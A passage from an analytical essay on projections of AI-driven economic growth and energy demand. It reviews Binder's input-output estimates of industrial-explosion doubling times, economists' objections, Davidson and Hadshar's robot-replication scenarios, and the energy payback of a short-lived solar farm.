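Nachtrieb and Smith also run a computer simulation that does separate the two kinds of demand, with AI growing at 15 per cent a year and everything else at 2 per cent. In the simulation the deuterium lasts until 2200, about 30 years longer than the formula predicts. They also project that AI will use as much electricity as the rest of the world by about 2050, though the date works out to 2056 from those growth rates and the 1.5 per cent share. AI wouldn't match all other energy use, most of which isn't electricity,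 until about 2070.

So the paper's results depend much less on the starting point than on 15 per cent growth continuing for a century. In 1975, von Hoerner forecast that energy use would grow at 7 per cent a year and warm the planet by one degree by about 2050. Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018) revisited his forecast in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. He had taken the 7 per cent from Western economies during a boom and applied it to the whole world. On his curve, humanity would now be using nearly twenty times as much energy as it does. World energy use has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1975, and at that rate Mullan and Haqq-Misra estimate that direct warming would reach 12 degrees around 2400. Nachtrieb and Smith have repeated von Hoerner's mistake by extrapolating from a much smaller part of the economy, at twice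 the growth rate.

Energy use need not keep growing exponentially. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Haqq-Misra et al., 2024) compares ten scenarios for the Earth 1,000 years from now, built from different combinations of political, economic and technological conditions. Energy use exceeds the sunlight reaching the planet in only one of them, in which artificial intelligences expand into space. Balbi and Lingam note that growth in that scenario is just 1 per cent a year. The scenarios are not data, and they come from researchers looking for signs of long-lived civilizations.

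### What could slow it down

Nachtrieb and Smith list several factors that might slow growth in AI's energy demand before it reaches a physical limit. If electricity runs short, its price will rise and AI services will become less profitable. Chips and software may become more efficient. Companies may shift their spending from training models, which takes enormous bursts of power, to running them, which takes far less per task. Developers may also run out of human-written text to train on, perhaps by 2032.

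Efficiency gains have done little to slow the growth in energy demand so far. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the energy needed per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Yet AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025 than the year before, and data centres as a whole used 17 per cent more. People used AI more, and for some tasks that need far more energy. Generating video, or having a model carry out a long series of steps on its own, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. Such tasks also make it less likely that running models will need much less power than training them.

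Shortages look more serious. Grid connections, chips and electrical equipment are hard to get, and the IEA expects a shortage of the memory that AI chips need to last until at least the end of 2027. It thinks these bottlenecks have made faster growth less likely in the near term. Companies also can no longer fund data-centre investment entirely on their own, so it now depends on whether lenders and investors expect a return.

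Even so, the IEA's central projection has data centres' electricity use rising from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, or about 14 per cent a year. Nachtrieb and Smith's rate is therefore a fair guess for data centres over the next few years. It is too low for AI-focused data centres, whose consumption the IEA expects to triple by 2030, or grow by about 25 per cent a year. The agency also sees some chance of higher demand after 2030 if the bottlenecks ease.

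If world energy use had begun growing at 15 per cent a year in 2024, it would be about five times as high by 2035. The IEA estimates that the extra economic growth from AI could make it 1 to 4 per cent higher in 2035 than it would otherwise be. The estimate assumes that AI makes people more productive at particular tasks, mostly in office work and mostly in rich countries. It would be far too low for an economy in which machines did nearly all the work and built more machines. Energy use might well grow by 15 per cent a year or more in such an economy, but the growth of data centres is not evidence that it would.

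## A fully automated economy built with today's machines

If machines did nearly all the work, an economy could grow only as fast as its factories, power plants and robots could make more of themselves. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts by Damon Binder, estimates this growth rate from US industrial statistics. Binder, a physicist by training, is a senior researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). He assumes that AI and robots can do every job that production requires, and that technology improves in no other way. He gets a doubling time of about 9 months if plants never stop and the economy reinvests everything it makes, and about 2.2 years if plants pause for maintenance and people consume a good part of the output.

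### How an economy copies itself

The estimate is based on input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s and used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Companion tables record the equipment and buildings that each industry holds and how quickly they wear out. The series uses the US tables for 2017, which it divides into 398 industries.

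The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast an economy can grow if it puts all its output into producing more. This rate, now called the Von Neumann growth rate, depends on producing goods in the right proportions. As a toy example, suppose an economy makes only machines and buildings. Making one machine a year takes one machine and two buildings. Putting up one building a year takes one machine and no buildings, since builders work outdoors. Labour is free and nothing wears out.

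In an economy with 20 machines and 20 buildings, 10 machines can work indoors and make 10 new machines a year, while the other 10 put up 10 buildings a year. Both stocks grow at a rate of 0.5 a year, so the same split keeps working as the economy grows. With 20 machines and only 10 buildings, just 5 machines fit indoors. The economy then makes 5 machines and 15 buildings a year, and the shortage of buildings limits machine output until the proportions improve.

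To find the best proportions, let m and b be the yearly output of machines and buildings. Producing them takes m + b machines and 2m buildings. If both stocks grow at rate g, then

m = g(m + b) and b = 2gm.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives 2g² + g = 1, so g is either 0.5 or −1. The second solution would require negative output, so g is 0.5.

The same calculation works for any number of industries. Write x for the list of outputs and B for the table of capital that each industry needs. Balanced growth requires x = gBx, or Bx = (1/g)x. Multiplying the list by the table has to return the same list, scaled by a single factor. Such a factor is called an eigenvalue, and in the toy economy it is 2. A theorem due to Perron and Frobenius guarantees that exactly one growth rate goes with positive output in every industry. The full version also allows for inputs that production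 uses up, Ax, and for replacing worn-out capital, Dx:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

If a tenth of the toy economy's machines and buildings wore out each year, its growth rate would fall from 0.5 to 0.4.

Real economies grow far more slowly because people have no reason to reinvest so much. Extra factories would stand idle without more workers to run them. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital.

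### The rate at each step

If labour is free and plants run as much as they do now, Binder calculates that the economy would grow at a rate of 0.61 a year, doubling in 1.1 years. Running every plant around the clock, with realistic pauses for maintenance and cooling, raises the rate to 0.85. Running without any pauses would raise it to 1.38, and he expects a robot economy to fall between these last two rates. He also did a coarser calculation for 18 rich countries, using 45 industries. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data he distrusts, their average rate with free labour is 0.54, so the result does not depend on a peculiarity of American industry.

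| What the estimate includes | Plants used as now | Around the clock, with pauses | Around the clock, no pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Worse ores and costlier energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Doubling time after all of these | 3.0 years | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

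**Robots and computing.** Binder prices a humanoid robot at 30,000 dollars, reasoning that it needs much the same parts as a car. If it works around the clock in place of people who earn 30 dollars an hour, it pays for itself in six weeks. For the robot's "brain" and for office work, he uses Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 10¹⁵ operations a second are plausibly enough to match a human brain. A server with eight current AI chips does about 30 times that and costs 425,000 dollars, including its share of the data centre. Running around the clock, it can replace about 130 people who each work about 2,000 hours a year. On those figures it pays for itself in two to three weeks, although Binder writes "about a week".

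Carlsmith's plausible range covers four orders of magnitude, so these cost estimates could be badly wrong. If robots and computing were ten times as expensive, the rate with pauses would fall to 0.46, which still means doubling in a year and a half. Binder granted in a reply to a reader that a 1,000-fold increase in computing costs could be "a strong drag", but he expected those costs to fall quickly. His expectation is reasonable, but it relies on technical progress, which he otherwise leaves out.

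Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the capital stock means mining about as much again, from worse deposits. Miners now dig ore with about 0.5 per cent copper. Binder estimates that they would need ore as poor as 0.37 per cent for an economy twice today's size and 0.15 per cent for one ten times the size. At 0.15 per cent, mines would need more than three times as much equipment per tonne of copper. Below roughly 0.1 per cent, the copper atoms are locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting them might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

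This slows growth less than one might expect, because mining is a small industry and a growing economy mostly needs steel, for which ore is plentiful. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised the problem of gold and silver, which are much rarer. By his quick estimate, extracting today's output of the two metals from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. Electronics need gold. Manufacturers would use less of it as the price rose, but a shortage of this kind might not show up in Binder's aggregated tables.

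**Energy.** Oil is a tighter limit. About 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that doubling the economy would take 700 to 1,000 billion of them, and that a fivefold expansion would take more than remains. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate.

The table allows for all of this by doubling the capital that mining and drilling need, which seems too small an adjustment. Binder's calculations for a fully electric economy use costs projected for 2030 and include pauses but not yet construction delays. They give a rate of 0.45 if all the power comes from solar panels with four hours of battery storage, and 0.50 if it comes from nuclear plants. Applying the last two steps to those rates gives a doubling time of roughly three to four years instead of 2.2. A mixture of sources might allow faster growth, but an economy several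 times today's size could not rely on oil.

**Construction delays.** A half-built factory produces nothing, and that lost time matters more when everything else is doubling. Binder assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Materials arrive throughout construction, so an average wait of six months corresponds to a year of building. Most factories now take one to two years, although Tesla built one in Shanghai in 168 days.

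**Consumption.** For the last step, Binder uses a standard formula for how much a society should save:

growth rate = (r − ρ) / η,

where r is the Von Neumann rate and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. The number η describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. His results match a ρ of 10 per cent a year and an η of 1.5, which means reinvesting a little over half of output in the case with pauses. He regards this as an illustration, since nobody knows how people would save in such an economy.

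### The years before growth speeds up

These rates apply to an economy designed for growth. Machinery's share of US output would have to rise from 1.1 per cent to about 17 per cent, and construction's from under 5 per cent to nearly 20 per cent. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long the change would take.

In a simple version, investors put a fraction f of national output each year into a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate g. If a dollar of yearly output needs κ dollars of capital, the new sector matches the old economy after

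T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gκ/f).

This takes around five years if early investment is 13 per cent of output, about the share the United States now invests in physical capital, and about twelve years if it is only 0.1 per cent. Early investment and the height of a ceiling both matter little because each affects the time only through its logarithm.

The main model has 71 industries and an imaginary planner who decides what to build while keeping everyone's consumption at or above today's level. Over a long period, the best plan is largely the same whether the planner ultimately wants more electricity or more shoes: build up the fastest-growing mix of industries first, then switch to the desired product near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long journey does best to head for the motorway first.

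Binder measures progress by the output of utilities, mainly electricity, because everything needs energy and the number of power plants grows slowly. If half of output is invested and new capital takes six months to come into use, energy output doubles after 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later. Tearing down offices and shops for their materials would save a few months at most. Robots would number about 20 million by the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth. He compares this with a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, which found production of 5 to 15 million humanoids a year plausible by 2030, given very strong demand.

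The physical ceilings are also measured in energy, so these doubling times can be used to estimate when growth would reach them. If the whole world followed this path after full automation, and each doubling after the first took between 1.2 and 2.2 years, energy use would equal the sunlight reaching the Earth after about 19 to 31 years. If the energy came from fuel, waste heat would add one degree of warming after 11 to 17 years. But Binder's ore estimates stop at an economy ten times today's size, little more than three doublings away. Beyond that, the calculation gives no particular reason to expect the rate to hold. Binder thinks AI would have transformed production by then, which could make growth faster.

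### Cheaper machines and older methods

Today's factories suit a world in which workers are expensive and borrowing is cheap. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers how much faster an automated economy could grow if it chose again from only the methods that companies use now or have used before.

Binder is most confident about the savings from removing whatever exists only for human workers, such as offices, canteen lunches, driver's cabs and payroll software. With construction as fast as the best current examples, this alone brings the growth rate to 0.88. He also considers running every plant as well as the best-managed ones, and building cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. Building a machine to last 30 years makes little sense if the economy will be a billion times larger before it wears out. And since a robot would cost about 8 per cent of a worker's wage, it would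 often be cheaper to add robots than to buy labour-saving equipment. All four changes together give rates between 1.28 and 1.41.

The US economy's Von Neumann rate has more than halved since 1947 because companies replaced workers with machinery, which made sense while labour was expensive. If labour were nearly free, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little equipment could be a better investment than a 2017 mill with five workers and much more equipment. Binder found 97 goods that he could compare across the tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017, and had a computer choose the best method for each. Combined with the other savings, this raises the rate to between 1.69 and 1.84.

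His central range is 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months before consumption. With the same savings formula as before, the doubling time rises to roughly 7 to 14 months. Many comparisons between decades use inflation-adjusted prices instead of physical quantities, and he did not recalculate the effect of worse ores. The figure of 0.88 has better support than any figure near 2.

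Construction delays also limit how much better methods can help. Take a single industry that would grow at rate a if new capital came into use at once. With a delay of τ years, its actual growth rate g satisfies

g = a × e^(−gτ).

With a one-year delay, an a of 0.8 gives a growth rate of 0.49. Making the capital ten times as productive raises a to 8, but the growth rate rises only to 1.6. Much faster growth would require equipment that is quicker to build, which Binder's fourth part and Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* discuss.

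### Why many economists expect less

Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, estimates that AI will raise world GDP by no more than 1 to 2 per cent in total over a decade. *Eureka all day long* explains that this estimate assumes AI will be cheaper than workers at only about 5 per cent of tasks, based partly on research from 2023. By contrast, a growth model from RAND suggests that an economy that embraced AI agents, which act on their own, could grow 3.8 percentage points a year faster than one that used AI only as a tool.

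Acemoglu and Binder answer different questions. Someone could accept all of Binder's arithmetic and still expect Acemoglu's figure for the next ten years if they thought most work would remain too hard for AI. Binder likewise says that forecasts of slow growth amount to forecasts that full automation won't happen.

In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published in Asterisk, the economist Matt Clancy agrees that AI of this kind would be transformative, but notes that earlier transformative technologies did not cause explosive growth. Unlike this kind of AI, none of those technologies could replace workers in general.

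That difference disappears if people remain essential for some tasks, because growth then depends on the part of the economy that is hardest to improve. Binder replies that workers freed from other jobs could do the remaining ones. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, and he thinks AI would probably have learned the last tasks by then. He assumes that former accountants can do whatever work is left, but his argument makes a few hard-to-automate tasks much less of an obstacle at the start. They would matter more later, since 20-fold growth is only a little over four doublings, and energy use would have to double 13 times to match the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

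Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reach a similar conclusion from standard growth theory in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. In one of their models, output is A × K^β, where K is capital, including AI workers, and A is the level of technology, which rises with research. New ideas get harder to find, so research raises A by less than past discoveries would suggest. Using a published estimate of this effect, they find that growth still accelerates as long as β is above about 0.68.

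Their other model has no technical progress at all. If s is the share of output that the economy saves, growth exceeds 30 per cent a year when an AI that does one person's work costs less than

150,000 dollars × s^(10/7).

They use Carlsmith's estimate of the brain to put the cost at about 15,000 dollars, so saving 20 per cent of output would be enough. Rich countries have often saved that much. This supports Binder's result by a different method, but it relies on the same uncertain figure for the brain.

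Erdil and Besiroglu see about even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen this century. They also cite Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, which tentatively gave explosive growth this century a 30 per cent chance if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Open Philanthropy also supported Erdil and Besiroglu's review, and Binder works for the organisation, which has since been renamed, so these estimates are less independent than they look.

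They complain that critics who cite physical limits rarely say how much growth those limits would allow. At 30 per cent a year, output doubles every 2.6 years. Even if energy use grew just as fast, it would take 34 years to match the sunlight reaching the Earth. Waste heat would become a problem sooner, but not in the first decade.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) argues that the results of the review and of Davidson's report follow almost automatically from treating workers as something the economy can accumulate. Growth can go on forever if output is exactly proportional to capital, but it eventually fades if output rises even slightly less than proportionally. The paper also questions whether research would continue to yield the same returns with vastly more researchers, because ideas for making better pizza do not necessarily help anyone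 make better hamburgers.

Binder assumes no new ideas, so the doubt about research does not affect him, but the point about proportionality does, because his tables imply that twice as many mines, factories and power plants always produce twice as much. Any departure from this matters more as capital grows. If output rose with capital to the power of 0.9 instead of 1, the growth rate would fall by a fifth by the time capital had grown tenfold, by 59 per cent after 13 doublings, and by 95 per cent after 44, the number needed to use the Sun's whole output (arithmetic). A small departure from proportionality would therefore leave the industrial explosion of the first decade nearly intact but greatly delay the use of the Sun's whole output.

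The Foundation also argues that people would run out of things to want. A rich car collector still has only 24 hours a day to drive, and if owners spent all their income on building more capital, production would outrun demand and profits would collapse. Binder replies that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That would create enough demand for three or four doublings of output, if the poor could afford the goods. Further growth would need some other purpose, such as military strength or projects in space.

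The Foundation still expects AI to speed up growth greatly for a while. It regards technology and institutions as the real sources of wealth, because workers who move from poor countries to the United States immediately close more than 40 per cent of the wage gap with Americans. Binder assumes that an economy many times larger would be at least as well run as the American economy was in 2017.

### How close full automation is

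A reader who shared Fin Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That depends mostly on whether AI and robots will ever be able to do all the work, and in 2026 they can't. Binder says current systems are not close to doing so and that his own attempts to automate his job have failed. Anthropic's figures likewise show Claude leading a quarter of the company's research and development, always under human supervision.

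Robots are further behind, and they matter more to this argument because the growth comes from building and manufacturing. Today's systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Binder thinks the machinery is good enough but has lacked a competent operator. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, and people have used remote-controlled machines for surgery and underwater construction. He expects that AI able to do any remote job could also operate a robot. This is plausible, but nobody has shown it, and today's robots are far from being able to repair a steel mill.

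Prices are closer to his assumptions. Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about 13,500 dollars, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for 20,000 dollars for its full-sized Optimus. We can't tell from either price what a robot that could replace a factory worker would cost.

The five biggest US technology firms spent 380 billion dollars on capital in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 are about twice that. Wachter and Wachter (2026) argue in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. The spending is evidence of what the firms expect, but even a boom big enough to repay them could fall far short of full automation. The money is also going mainly into computing, whereas in Binder's fastest-growing economy data centres account for only 0.5 per cent of output, and machinery and construction together account for over a third.

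In *Taking AGI literally bananas* (2026), the economist Tom Cunningham starts with 100 million AI systems in the United States, each able to do a person's work, and assumes that their number doubles every year. He chose 100 million because about that many top-end AI chips may exist by 2030. On the usual assumption that labour earns two-thirds of income, doubling effective labour would raise GDP by 59 per cent (Cunningham gives a third, which looks like a slip). As capital caught up, GDP would soon be doubling roughly every year. A standard economic model therefore gives a similar answer to Binder's if a chip can do a person's job. This does not confirm Binder's rate, because the model assumes the annual doubling of AI systems.

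### Competition and restraint

A society could also decide not to grow this fast. Governments could restrict robots, or people could prefer to consume more and invest less. Binder doubts that such restraint would last, because those who held back would soon be much weaker than those who didn't.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the example of two countries of equal size whose economies could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year if they reinvested everything. One does, while the other reinvests half and grows at 0.4. The first country's output is e^(0.8), or about 2.2, times the second's after two years and about five times after four. Since military power depends on industrial output, the country that reinvests everything could build far more weapons, and its rival would be under pressure to copy it.

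The same reasoning applies to bans. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would go to another state. If the United States banned them and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from acquiring the technology, and the reward for breaking the agreement would keep growing. Erdil and Besiroglu likewise think regulation could prevent explosive growth, but that this would generally require lasting global coordination.

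The example makes the pressure look more immediate than it would be. It assumes that both economies have already reached their fastest-growing mix, but getting there takes years. In the second part's model of the transition, with a six-month delay for new capital, a country that reinvests as much as it usefully can doubles its energy output after 4.1 years, and one that reinvests half does so after 4.3 years. Early on, the shortage of machinery holds both back, and extra saving hardly helps. The second doubling comes after 6.0 years for the first country and 6.6 for the second.

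A country could therefore let its people consume half of what they produce for several years without falling far behind. It would fall much further behind if it refused to automate at all, since its rival's energy output would double in about four years and quadruple in about six. An agreement would be easiest to reach in those first four years, because neither side would yet have a decisive lead and new factories and power plants are hard to hide.

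## Self-replicating factories that double in weeks

Binder's estimates so far use machines that companies already run or have run. If AI systems also designed better machines, a doubling every year or so would be only the starting speed. In what they call a rough research note, written for the research organisation Forethought in 2025, Davidson and Hadshar argue that robot numbers could eventually double in days or weeks. In the fourth part of his series, Binder calculates how quickly a power supply could produce the energy needed to build a second one, and gets a doubling time of about two weeks.

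### From human hands to nanotechnology

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to automate office work before physical work, partly because far more data exists on how people do office work. The industrial explosion would therefore begin with AI-directed human labour, in which people do the physical work and AI tells them how. Workers might wear cameras and microphones, and AI would use the recordings to advise each worker and coordinate large projects.

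By one estimate, using AI to direct human workers could raise physical output about tenfold. Studies of mostly manual jobs suggest that the very best workers produce 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average, so good advice might nearly double output per worker. Top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Office workers who lose their jobs to AI could double the manual workforce. Multiplying two, three and two gives 12, which is rounded to ten.

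The doubling of the workforce looks doubtful, because most of the world's workers already do manual jobs. David Manheim objected in the other direction, that a few workers may be many times better than the rest, so copying them would gain much more. Neither point addresses the gap between labour and output, which seems to me the larger problem. For example, a bricklayer who works four times as fast needs four times as many bricks.

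The next stage is autonomous robot factories, where machines do all the physical work, including making more machines. The whole collection of mines, factories and robots has to be able to copy itself, but no single robot does. Many of the first robots would probably be humanoid, because today's equipment suits human bodies.

The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures. In the Forethought podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill call this atomically precise manufacturing and discuss the case for weekly doubling times.

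### The first doubling

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial speed of the robot factories in two ways. One compares what factories are worth with what they produce. US manufacturing held 5.4 trillion dollars' worth of physical capital in 2022 and added 2.6 trillion dollars of value. (The essay has billions, which does not affect the ratio.) If all that value took the form of new factories and machines, it would match the existing stock after

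5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years.

This calculation leaves out the cost of labour, but they think the gain from running day and night would outweigh it. Better management by AI might cut the time by a further factor of two to four, so they estimate a year or less.

The other estimate starts from wages. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock, and twice as productively, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes that factory owners can spread the cost of a factory over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, a new factory would have to earn back its cost in one year, so the factory's share of each robot's price would rise tenfold. After allowing for this, the expense of building quickly and the savings on human engineers, they again get about a year,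 though they trust this method less.

Binder also gets about a year, from input-output tables. The agreement counts for less because Davidson and Hadshar thank him for suggesting their first method. They are also not entirely consistent, since they give "a few years" at the end of their appendix. They note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled in number about every two years when demand was strong. The latest doubling in the world's stock of robots took six years.

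All of this assumes that the economy reinvests everything it makes. In a reply to a reader, Davidson and Hadshar acknowledged that doublings would take five times as long if people kept consuming four-fifths of output.

### Learning by building

Manufacturers usually get better at making something as they make more of it. Its cost tends to fall by a similar fraction each time total production doubles, a pattern economists call a learning curve. If making a robot takes half as much work, a given number of robots can make new ones twice as fast, so the growth rate doubles.

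Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy learning curve for robots, so they collected figures for other industries.

| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots, according to ARK Invest, which gives no raw data | 1 |

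The figures for agriculture, the whole economy and chips count doublings in research spending instead of production, so they are not strictly comparable with the others. Davidson and Hadshar judge from this evidence that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, and the first three take a year each. The next three take 18 months altogether, the three after that take nine months, and so on. The total never exceeds six years, however many doublings there are. If the growth rate doubles after every doubling, the limit is two years, and if it doubles after every five, the limit is ten. This growth curve, like the one Roodman fitted to world output, reaches infinity on a finite date, so something has to stop the growth before then.

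Davidson and Hadshar expect energy to limit the number of robots on Earth. If each robot used about 100 watts, as a human body does, 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 10¹⁴ of them. Companies had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots when the essay appeared, so reaching that limit would take a billionfold increase, or 30 doublings. If the growth rate doubled after every five doublings of the robot population, robots would by then be doubling every six days. If it doubled after every three, they would be doubling every nine hours, and if it doubled after every one, in less than a second. That last result is absurd, which is a good reason not to trust any learning curve over 30 doublings.

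Humanoid robots can double 30 times because they start from almost nothing, but the mines, steel mills and power stations that would have to multiply with them already exist in large numbers. Davidson and Hadshar list this as a big uncertainty. World energy use can double only nine times before it equals 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth. If the learning curve applies to the whole industrial economy, those nine doublings would shorten the doubling time from a year to about six and a half weeks with costs halving every three doublings, or to three and a half months with costs halving every five (arithmetic). If costs halve every ten doublings, the slow end of the range for energy, growth would end up less than twice as fast as at the start.

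One reader suggested that superintelligent machines would need fewer doublings, because they would learn more from each robot they built. Davidson and Hadshar replied that this would give a single jump in speed. If machines learned ten times as much per robot, they might reach a one-month doubling time with 10 billion robots instead of 100 billion. From then on, each halving of the cost would take as many doublings as before.

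### Flies, rats and algae

To estimate how fast replication could ultimately become, Davidson and Hadshar look at living things. Small organisms generally multiply faster than large ones, and geometry helps to explain why. An organism of length L takes in material through its surface, which is proportional to L², but needs an amount proportional to L³ to make a copy of itself. The time required is therefore proportional to

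L³ / L² = L,

so something a tenth as long could in principle copy itself ten times as fast.

Some bacteria double in hours. Wolffia, a floating plant the size of a pinhead, can double in a day, according to the Salk Institute (2021). Fruit flies kept at 29 °C become adults in seven days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. If every egg survived, two flies could become 202 in eight days, a doubling time of a little over one day. Rats take about six weeks to double in good conditions.

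Davidson and Hadshar rely mainly on the flies and the rats because animals with brains might manage the varied behaviour an economy requires. They originally described days or weeks as an upper bound on the speed of replication, but conceded the point when a reader asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible design, given that the cheetah's speed is not a limit for machines. Engineers might outdo evolution, but it is unclear whether anything as simple as a fruit fly could rebuild an industrial economy, so the true limit could be faster or slower than days or weeks.

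Another reader proposed growing engineered creatures the size of flies and merging them into large robots through something like metamorphosis. One gram of these creatures, doubling every two days, would grow in 100 days into enough material for ten billion robots of 100 kilograms each. Davidson and Hadshar answered that metamorphosis transforms a single animal rather than combining many, and that bigger and more sophisticated organisms take longer to reproduce. Their answer is also a reason to doubt that a whole economy could double in days, since much of an economy consists of large and complicated things.

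Binder notes that the fastest algae double every couple of hours, but he does not think anything like them could power an economy, because they cannot generate electricity, form large stable structures or send energy over long distances. Algae and duckweed do show that replication powered by sunlight need not be slow. One of Davidson and Hadshar's readers had objected that a solar panel takes about a year to produce the energy that went into making it. That is true of today's panels, and Binder calculates how well improved panels could do.

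### Energy payback time

The energy payback time of a power system is the time it needs to produce the energy used to build it. A panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 megajoules a day has a payback time of ten days. If T is the payback time and g is the growth rate, then even if everything else is free,

g ≤ 1/T, so the doubling time is at least 0.69 × T.

The doubling time can be shorter than the payback time because new panels help make more panels as soon as they are installed, by supplying some of the power.

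Binder first applies the same idea to today's industries, using the US tables with robots in place of workers. Solar electricity has a payback time of 1.6 years, compared with about 19 days for steel and 29 for machine tools, so energy limits how fast a solar-powered economy can grow. Its maximum growth rate is 0.48 a year, versus 1.15 for an economy that burns fossil fuels.

Making materials with much less energy would help, but thermodynamics sets a minimum, which chemists call the Gibbs free energy of synthesis. Iron ore, for example, contains iron bound to oxygen, and no process can separate them with less than a certain amount of energy. For most materials the minimum is between a few and a few tens of megajoules per kilogram. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum, and decades of engineering have barely improved on that. Copper is different because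 burning off the sulphur in its ore releases more energy than freeing the metal requires. Most of the energy used to produce copper goes into crushing about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal.

Since the energy per kilogram cannot fall very far, the big savings have to come from using fewer kilograms.

### A solar farm that lasts a year

Most of a modern solar panel's weight helps it survive 25 years outdoors, but a fast-growing economy would not need panels to last that long. Binder designs a panel to last one year. It is a plastic film that rolls out over the ground, with steel staples to hold it down, and it weighs about 100 grams per square metre. Two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light strongly, generate the electricity. Each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick.

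A square metre takes 4.08 megajoules to make. At a sunny site it delivers 40 watts, averaged over day and night, so it pays back its energy in

4,080,000 joules / 40 watts = 102,000 seconds, or 28 hours.

But people and factories also need power at night and far from where it is generated. Binder adds cables, voltage converters, 1,000 kilometres of aluminium power line and iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron compounds into metal and release it by letting the metal rust. These raise the payback time to 10.4 days. Nearly two-thirds of the energy used to build the system goes into cables, converters and power lines. If every material took only the thermodynamic minimum energy to make, the payback time would still be 3.4 days.

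The doubling time is also longer because builders have to spend energy before the new system delivers any. In an economy growing at rate g per day, energy spent s days early counts e^(gs) times as much. Construction delays have the same effect in Binder's earlier estimates. He estimates that the wait averages 2.4 days if robots are plentiful and all the factories are close together.

Factories also take energy to build. An aluminium smelting cell takes 2.6 terajoules to build, and the metal it produces in a year takes 62 terajoules to make. After 16 days, which Binder calls the breakeven time, the cell has produced metal that took as much energy to make as the cell took to build. Spread over a full year's output, building the cell adds only about 4 per cent to the energy needed to make the metal. But in an economy growing at 5.4 per cent a day, the average machine is only 19 days old, and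 building the cell adds more than 80 per cent.

Binder repeats this for 36 processes. For each one, he multiplies its share of the payback time by its breakeven time, and the products add up to K = 154 (in days squared). The payback time is then 10.4 + gK. Since growth at the fastest rate requires g times the payback time to equal one,

154g² + 10.4g = 1,

which gives g = 0.054 a day.

| What the bound includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
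|---|---|---|
| Energy to make the solar farm, batteries and power line | 35 | 7 days |
| The same, with time for processing and installation | 29 | 9 days |
| Energy to build the factories as well, without delays | 20 | 13 days |
| Factories and all these delays | 16 | 16 days |

Other versions of the design, with shorter power lines or no batteries, have doubling times of 9 to 23 days. If materials also waited up to 12 days at every step of the supply chain, the range would be about ten days to a month.

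The energy costs of today's materials come from industrial data, but nobody has built the system itself. Laboratory solar cells with two perovskite layers have reached 28 per cent efficiency, but nobody makes them on a large scale. One catalyst in the batteries would have to last a year, and researchers have shown it working for only hundreds of hours. Binder developed the design with the AI model Claude, which also sized the factories and estimated how long each would take to build, usually two to three weeks. As a check, he replaced those factories with ones that use as much capital as today's, and the doubling time rose from 13 days to 32, before accounting for delays. The result therefore depends on building factories very quickly, but not heavily on their using less capital than today's.

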